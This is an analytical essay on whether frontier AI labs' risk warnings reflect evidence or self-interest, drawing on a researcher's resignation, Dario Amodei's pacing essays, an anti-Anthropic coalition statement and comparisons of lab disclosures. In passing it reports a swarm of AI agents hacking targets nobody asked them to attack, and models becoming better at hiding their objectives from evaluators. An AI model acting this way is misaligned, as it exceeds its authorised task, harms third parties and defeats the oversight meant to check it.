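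In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, Coxon also gave an insider's view of how people at the lab saw their rivals. He described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help to justify pushing ahead. If people at a lab believe worse things about their rivals than the evidence supports, and those beliefs favour building faster, that is close to motivated reasoning. But this was an impression, and he hedged it. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, though he feared it would. His resignation revealed his beliefs, but no hidden test result or broken rule.

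Some people doubted that he had been there long enough to judge. The political scientist Ian Bremmer, quoted in Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), expressed surprise at such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon said it was four months. Either is a short time to learn how a company makes decisions, and his job was to train models rather than assess their dangers. The objection is weaker against what he said about the industry, since he had worked in it for three years.

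Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that neither company had an immediate comment when the Associated Press first asked. According to paddo, Anthropic later told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Paddo thought Amodei gave up nothing by agreeing. Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving models might be necessary, while Amodei wanted to slow the pace without stopping training. In the report carried by ABC News, the Associated Press wrote that the companies saw the post as an opportunity to highlight their own safety efforts.

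Anthropic would have had reason to answer this way whether or not its reasoning was motivated. A more revealing answer would have addressed the claim about paranoia, for example by explaining what Anthropic believes its rivals would do if it slowed down and what evidence would change its mind.

Colleagues' reactions were more unusual. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed the company was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, backed the account (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

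So at least some senior staff at Anthropic can say alarming things in public under their own names. That makes silence there stronger evidence that staff have no objection, but mainly about the risks of advanced AI. Anthropic's leaders have long said that advanced AI might be catastrophic, so an employee who repeats this isn't contradicting them. Admitting that there is no plan is more awkward for the company. Neither statement shows what would happen to an employee who said during launch week that the model should not be sold.

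The same limitation applies to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. Lichtenberg notes that the signers included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist. An employee risks little by signing a letter that company leaders have also signed. The signatures are therefore good evidence that concern is widespread, but very little evidence that staff would oppose their own management.

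The size of Coxon's audience doesn't make his claims more credible either. His first post had 169 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024. Lichtenberg describes how a belief can spread because people keep seeing it repeated, whether or not it is true. The three colleagues who backed Coxon had read his post first, so they were not independent witnesses, though they probably held their opinions before he wrote it.

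### People who leave and people who stay

Coxon says he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and Alexander thinks he probably gave up millions of dollars. Few people would do that for a warning they didn't believe, so the sacrifice is strong evidence that he was sincere. He still held shares in OpenAI, but a ban on improving models would presumably have lowered their value.

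Giving up a fortune over a belief shows how firmly someone holds it, but isn't evidence that the belief is right. The sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 forecasting exercise were presumably all sincere, yet their estimates differed by a factor of more than 100. Someone who has made such a sacrifice may also find the belief harder to abandon afterwards.

The number of dissenters is also hard to interpret. In the earlier example, 2% of employees would object to a safety argument even if they had seen no serious flaw in it. At a company with 1,000 technical staff, about 20 would object to a sound argument. If ten employees had seen a real flaw, the expected number would rise only to about 23, too small a change to distinguish from chance. A reader learns more from the content of the objections. For example, three people who independently point to the same untested assumption deserve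 more attention than twenty who are generally worried.

The public also hears about only some departures. Newspapers will print the story of a researcher who leaves because a lab has become reckless, but one who leaves because the lab is too cautious may just take a job elsewhere. Counting public resignations would therefore overstate the share of departing staff who are alarmed, although fear of lawsuits or of losing future work could hide some alarmed departures too.

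Staying at the company is weak evidence of approval. People who stay may judge the work sound, and they know as much as those who leave, often more, so it would be unfair to assume the company has bought their silence. But they may also stay because they have unvested shares or think they can do more good from inside. Hubinger stayed while saying openly that the company had no plan for the central problem.

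Resignations also change the mix of views inside the lab. In the earlier group of 100 researchers, half put a risk at 5% and half at 15%. If 20 of the more worried half resign, the average among those who remain falls from 10% to 8.75%, although nobody has changed their mind. The resignations may alert the public while making the lab's next internal estimate more reassuring.

A lab could correct for this by recording its staff's estimates before anyone leaves. An outside body could ask every employee the same few questions each quarter, such as how likely a particular safeguard is to fail within three months, and withhold their names from the lab. When people resigned, it could compare their past answers with those of people who stayed, and later score both groups against what happened. A record of accurate forecasts from those who left would be much harder for the lab to dismiss than a resignation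 letter.

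## Whether labs' public warnings follow evidence or interest

Jacob Coxon gave up shares to warn the public about AI. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI gave similar warnings, although both companies had been planning to sell shares. A company can benefit from calling its own product dangerous, even though doing so seems to go against its interest. The makers of Suboxone and CFCs did this when they had something better to sell.

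### A call to slow down

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) the weekend after Coxon resigned. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

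Amodei's plan had three steps. Each lab would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and Anthropic promised to do so at once. Labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue, but companies would spend more time making each model safe. He thought labs could do this "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

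By his own account, then, Anthropic could become more careful without losing its position. That is convenient for Anthropic, but any workable agreement between competitors has to let them largely keep their positions, because a company will rarely accept a limit that puts it behind its rivals.

An Associated Press report carried by ABC News asked what the labs stood to gain. Experts and former government evaluators said the labs seemed to want public favour and a say in their own safety rules. Midterm elections were also approaching, and the labs needed new capital. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

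The same suspicion had arisen in June. The Miami Herald pointed out that three days after Anthropic announced it had confidentially submitted a draft of its share-offering document, the company warned that AI might soon improve itself. Anthropic had asked the world to keep "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Keeping that option would cost the company much less than the industry-wide pause that Fortune (2026) reported it was urging.

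The three-day gap could be a coincidence, because labs issue warnings often. If a company publishes one prominent warning a month on a random day, there is about a 23% chance (7 ÷ 30) that it will fall within three days of any given filing.

The companies' later decisions about their share offerings are a little more informative. On September 11, Altman dropped OpenAI's plan to list in 2026, citing safety concerns. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic went ahead on November 19 and raised more than $81 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, the largest share offering ever. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere but considers him "not worried enough to delay going public". By that standard, Altman, whom Karpf trusts less, was more worried than Amodei. But a company would also have waited if it expected nervous investors to pay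 less for its shares.

### Three alleged motives

Critics suggest three motives for the warnings: to advertise the product, to distract people from the harm AI already does, and to bring in rules that burden competitors.

According to the advertising theory, labs' warnings help sell their models because customers will expect a model capable of threatening humanity to be good at office work too. Some of Anthropic's evidence could serve as both warning and advertising. In June, the company supported its warning by reporting that Claude now wrote more than 80% of its merged code and that Anthropic's engineers shipped about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

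If Anthropic were using the danger as advertising, though, it should have stressed it most to investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the share-offering document closely and concluded that the company had greatly played down the danger and tried to sound normal. It instead promoted recursive self-improvement to investors, which Mowshowitz identified as the core of the business plan. The evidence therefore fits a company advertising its capability better than one advertising the danger.

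Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as the military use of AI. The labs might also prefer to avoid discussing the environmental cost of data centres, mass surveillance and AI systems that hack without permission.

Anthropic's record fits this theory poorly on several of those subjects. Amodei made a hacking incident one of his two main reasons for slowing down. Anthropic had also refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic fought the Pentagon in court over these uses, which a company trying to keep surveillance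 and warfare out of the news would be unlikely to do. The theory fits data centres better. Shoker may also be right about the effect of the warnings, since they can crowd out other subjects without anyone intending it.

The most common accusation is that the labs want rules that will hurt their competitors. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes the venture capitalist Roger McNamee, who thinks the labs are trying to get the government to ban competing open-source products in the name of safety. Chinese companies offer many of the same capabilities at a fraction of the price, so the motive is plausible.

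However, Amodei's plan is an odd way to pursue it. His limits on the pace of progress would bind labs in democratic countries first, so Chinese companies could catch up unless governments also reached an international agreement. He does want the United States to keep its export controls, which would slow Chinese labs directly. This fits McNamee's theory, but it also fits a sincere fear of authoritarian governments with powerful AI.

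Karpf makes the accusation more broadly, arguing that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because the government would force other companies to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. But a company that believed in a practice would also adopt it first and then want everyone to follow. Proposals that would burden the company more than its competitors are better evidence of sincerity.

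In November, Amodei made a proposal that might go against Anthropic's interest. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggested legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had just told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve such self-improvement. A strict limit that its rivals could evade would therefore hurt Anthropic badly, but a loose limit, or one that Congress never passes, would not hurt it.

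### Scott Alexander's reply

The blogger Scott Alexander, who had warned against careless accusations of bias in 2019, argued in October 2026 that all three stories are clearly false. He gave three premises:

1. AI experts with no tie to the big companies worry just as much.
2. The companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies.
3. As corporate plots, the alleged schemes would be very stupid.

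To support the premise about experts, Alexander cites a survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. In 2024, over half of them put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 10% or more. Amodei puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10% and 25%, which is not far from the estimates of researchers who have no financial stake in his company.

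Alexander gives no matching figure for company employees, so the survey doesn't establish that outsiders worry "just as" much. Academics who study AI also benefit if people think the field is important, and worried researchers may be more willing to answer such a survey. Still, the finding makes it hard to argue that only people who profit from the warnings believe them.

The survey question was also more general than the one in dispute. A researcher who sees a 10% chance that AI will eventually end in disaster need not believe that a swarm could seize the internet within a year, or that labs should negotiate limits among themselves. The survey therefore supports the labs' belief in the danger much better than it supports their plans.

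Alexander's evidence that Amodei worried early is stronger. In October 2013, before he worked in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about how to keep superintelligent AI from destroying humanity. In 2017, while at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO.

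Amodei feared the danger before the company existed. He also had the general idea of coordination by then, which anticipates two of the three steps in the 2026 essay. This is close to a test of whether a warning came before the commercial interest, and he passes it where Suboxone's maker failed. He was talking about the danger thirteen years before the share sale, which counts against the claim that he invented it to sell shares.

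The weakest premise is that the plot would have been too stupid to try. The warnings did have drawbacks for the companies. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX". Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that in November nonprofits sued Anthropic, OpenAI and three other developers to block more advanced models, citing the leaders' own warnings. But Anthropic still broke the record for a share offering, and nobody knows whether it would have raised more by keeping quiet. Companies also do stupid things, so a plan's stupidity is limited evidence that nobody tried it.

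More importantly, all three premises are arguments against a plot, but motivated reasoning doesn't require one. The leaders could be entirely sincere about the danger, as Alexander says, and still be too easily persuaded that the right response is one acceptable to their companies.

### What early sincerity leaves open

We can learn little from Amodei's early statements about how he judges when to slow down, because the scientific and commercial cases for slowing down both improved between 2023 and 2026. He thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. That is a reasonable argument, but OpenAI had the strongest models in 2023, so a pause then would have left Anthropic behind. By September 2026, Karpf judged that Anthropic was winning, so a slowdown would preserve its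 lead.

Critics should be careful with that coincidence. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026. If so, a slowdown would have given Anthropic time to catch up. Critics can find a motive whether the company is ahead or behind, so its position in the race is weak evidence that its warnings are self-interested.

Amodei's forecast is easier to test. If he was right, agents should be capable of taking over the internet by about September 2027. Testers could build a closed copy of a large network and measure how much of it a swarm of agents can seize and hold. If the best agents of 2027 fall far short of taking over the network, Amodei will have overstated the urgency. He could still have been sincere, and a successful slowdown might explain the result.

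Judgments about the remedy need a different check, since the same danger could justify several policies. Karpf mentions Lina Khan's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce existing rules more aggressively and hold the industry liable for harm. A lab may have good reasons to support evaluators it invites but oppose liability it can't control. If so, it should be able to explain why its preferred remedy would prevent more harm, not merely why it is more practical.

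The leaders' view of their own role is the hardest of the three to check against what they said before they had a stake. Amodei says he concluded before he founded Anthropic that a careful company could lower the overall risk. But someone considering starting a company already has something to gain from that conclusion. Others shared his fear and drew the opposite lesson. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation long worried about superintelligence, later signed a public statement against Anthropic. So fear alone can't explain why Amodei thinks his company should be at the frontier.

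### The argument that a careful lab must lead

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Other companies or governments will build very powerful AI whether or not the careful lab does.
2. A careful lab near the front can make the outcome safer.
3. This benefit outweighs the harm it does by making everyone move faster.
4. The lab will remain careful, even when care becomes expensive.
5. So the careful lab should stay at the front.

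One of two accounts of how the lab would make the outcome safer is Amodei's "Race to the Top", in which competitors copy a careful company's good practices because employees and customers want them. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost without fail become much more interested in the practice.

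In *Against SURA* (2026), Alexander defends another account, which he calls Plan C. He would prefer a global pause. If governments can't agree on one, he wants the careful companies to get as far ahead as possible, then stop and use their lead to make the technology safe, releasing it just before less careful competitors catch up. He admits the plan is dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if a pause fails.

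Amodei rejects the idea that a careful lab should simply rush to finish first. He accepts a "real tension", because a leading company has more influence on others but also speeds up the field. He believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall.

Whether a careful company reduces risk by joining the race depends heavily on how much it speeds up development. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds the technology first and 10% if the careful one does. If the careful company has an even chance of getting there first, the overall risk falls to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%. But the extra competition may make everyone hurry, which adds risk whoever wins. The careful company's entry reduces the overall risk only if this adds less than 5 percentage points. Nobody has measured the real figure, so people who want the company to exist can sincerely choose an estimate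 below 5.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He argues that it is almost the same as an openly domineering plan for America to race ahead. In both, people who consider themselves the good side accelerate to gain more room to act before the bad side catches up. The intentions differ, but the behaviour is the same until the leader is supposed to stop. An outsider who waits until then to see which kind of company is leading will find out too late to do anything about it.

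### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, attacked the argument. *The MisAnthropic Statement* declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to build it first, and of using its safety image to win over investors, employees and the public. It also accused the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. More than 1,000 people signed within a week.

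*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also said Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, alleged motivated reasoning rather than lying when he warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

The signatories are unusually varied, including campaigners who want to stop AI development, the founder of a movement that wants to speed it up, Nobel laureates, novelists and defenders of open-source software. The Center for AI Safety called the coalition rare. A shared bias is less likely to explain agreement among people with such different interests than agreement within one camp. But they may have signed for opposite reasons. Some think Anthropic is building something too dangerous, while others may mainly object to a company claiming special authority because of the danger.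 We can't tell from the number of signatures how many people hold either view.

Some signatories have interests of their own, since they run or helped to found other AI companies. The timing also served the organisers, who could expect more attention just before a record share sale. These interests don't make the accusations false, just as Anthropic's interests don't make its warnings false.

The evidence supports some of the accusations better than others. Anthropic did drop its unilateral commitment to pause, but it did so in a public document that defended the change at length, so "quietly" seems unfair. The company does warn about AI self-improvement while pursuing it. Whether its lobbying was self-serving depends on what it sought in each bill, which outsiders could compare with its public proposals.

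However, none of them compares Anthropic with its competitors. The signatories write that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. The argument for leading depends on whether Anthropic is safer than whoever would replace it, which could be true even if Anthropic is not safe.

Amodei's second essay, published the same month, is the fullest statement of the company's side. He argues that careful choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

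That is a stated response with no threshold. Amodei doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind or who would judge it. Nor does falling behind refute the argument, since he thinks that the Race to the Top still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic therefore has a reason to keep building whether it is ahead or behind. To make the argument testable, it would have to say which observations would count against it. Some candidates are:

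- **Competitors don't copy its practices.** Outsiders could list what Anthropic adopted first and see whether other labs followed sooner than they adopted practices that it never promoted. The record so far is mixed. Altman promised outside evaluators the same access on the weekend of Amodei's essay, but both labs were also reacting to the same break-in and the same resignation.
- **Competitors copy its retreats.** If a leader's example pulls others up, its weaker promises should pull them down. A rival that cited Anthropic's change of policy to justify its own would be direct evidence of harm.
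- **Competitors speed up when it releases a model.** If their next releases regularly come sooner than planned after an Anthropic launch, its influence on speed may outweigh its influence on safety.
- **It never spends its lead.** Holding back Mythos Preview in April is the best example of Anthropic doing so. Mowshowitz reads the share-offering document as saying that, apart from embedded evaluators, the company will slow down only if the whole industry does. If it repeatedly led and never delayed, Plan C would lose its main justification.

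Anthropic could dispute the results of any of these tests, particularly because a rival's reasons for hurrying are hard to establish. It could reduce that problem by publishing predictions beforehand, such as which of its new practices other labs will adopt within a year.

### Comparing what a lab tells different audiences

Outsiders can run another test without the lab's help. They compare what the lab has told regulators, investors, customers and the public about one factual question, and check whether the differences match what each audience would like to hear. Emphasis will vary for honest reasons, so the test works best when the question has a definite answer and the statements cover the same period and use terms the same way.

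In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One of its new models, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the long-term trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organisational investment.

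*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 29) describes an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the lab, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. A speed-up would be a warning sign to readers concerned with safety, but good news to customers and investors.

Several innocent explanations would remove the conflict. Something may have changed in the weeks between the two statements. Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI helps the company release models more often, which doesn't necessarily make each one more capable. AI can also be a major factor in progress without speeding it up. Suppose a lab's models improve by 10 points a year, all from human work. If gains become harder to find, people might contribute only 6 points the next year and AI the other 4. The lab would then depend heavily on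 AI while improving at the same rate as before.

If Argon is among the gains Kavukcuoglu had in mind, the explanations for its score are harder to reconcile. Google DeepMind could settle the question by updating the capability index from its October report and estimating what the score would have been without AI's help. Until it does, the two statements are a good reason to ask about bias but only weak evidence of it.

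Outsiders can compare Anthropic's share-offering document with its safety reports. In the document, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said it may become less able to measure whether its models share its aims, because the models are getting better at hiding their objectives. The risk-factor section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

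Readers still disagreed about whether Anthropic had been frank. Nolan thought these might be the wildest risk disclosures ever made by a company going public. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that the filing included little about risks to everyone else. Much of the disagreement comes from what each reader compared the filing with. Its warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies, but mild compared with Amodei's essays. Only the second comparison tests whether Anthropic tells different audiences different things.

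Anthropic's mild wording for investors counts against the theory that it uses danger as advertising. However, in September Amodei told the public that recursive self-improvement "must be pursued very carefully, if at all", and a month later investors learned that the business depended on it. Both statements could be true, since a company in a race may need something it considers dangerous. But "if at all" suggests that Anthropic might choose to do without it, and the business plan leaves little room for that choice.

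Anthropic's statements about its threshold for AI research, which is a doubling in the pace of progress, allow a closer comparison.

| When (2026) | Where | What Anthropic said |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | The speed-up was less than two |
| By early November | First amendment to the share-offering document | It "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 9 | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met it, though the assessment was uncertain |
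| November 10 | Second amendment | It had met the threshold, judging by its rate of progress and the models it expected |

The last two statements came one day apart. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both can be true, because the system card concerned a single model and the amendment concerned the direction of the company's research. Even so, someone who read only the system card would have been more reassured than an investor who read the amendment.

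The law may explain part of the difference. American companies can be liable for misleading investors in a share-offering document, so their lawyers have good reason to disclose anything that might matter. Fast progress also attracts investors, so the company would have had both legal and commercial reasons to make the stronger statement. METR had published its own estimate of the speed-up on November 5, so new evidence may also have contributed.

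In August, Anthropic privately estimated a value just below two but publicly reported only "less than two." The phrase "may imminently meet" is closer to the private estimate, so investors may have received a more informative description in November than the public did in August. The difference would be more troubling if the company had written both descriptions on the same day.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences is better at catching one that adjusts its story than one that has persuaded itself. People who sincerely believe a convenient conclusion will tell everyone the same thing and pass the test. But the comparison takes little effort, and there will soon be more statements to compare. As a listed company, Anthropic must now report to investors every quarter, so outsiders can check whether each important claim in its next risk report also appears in the financial filing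 closest in date.
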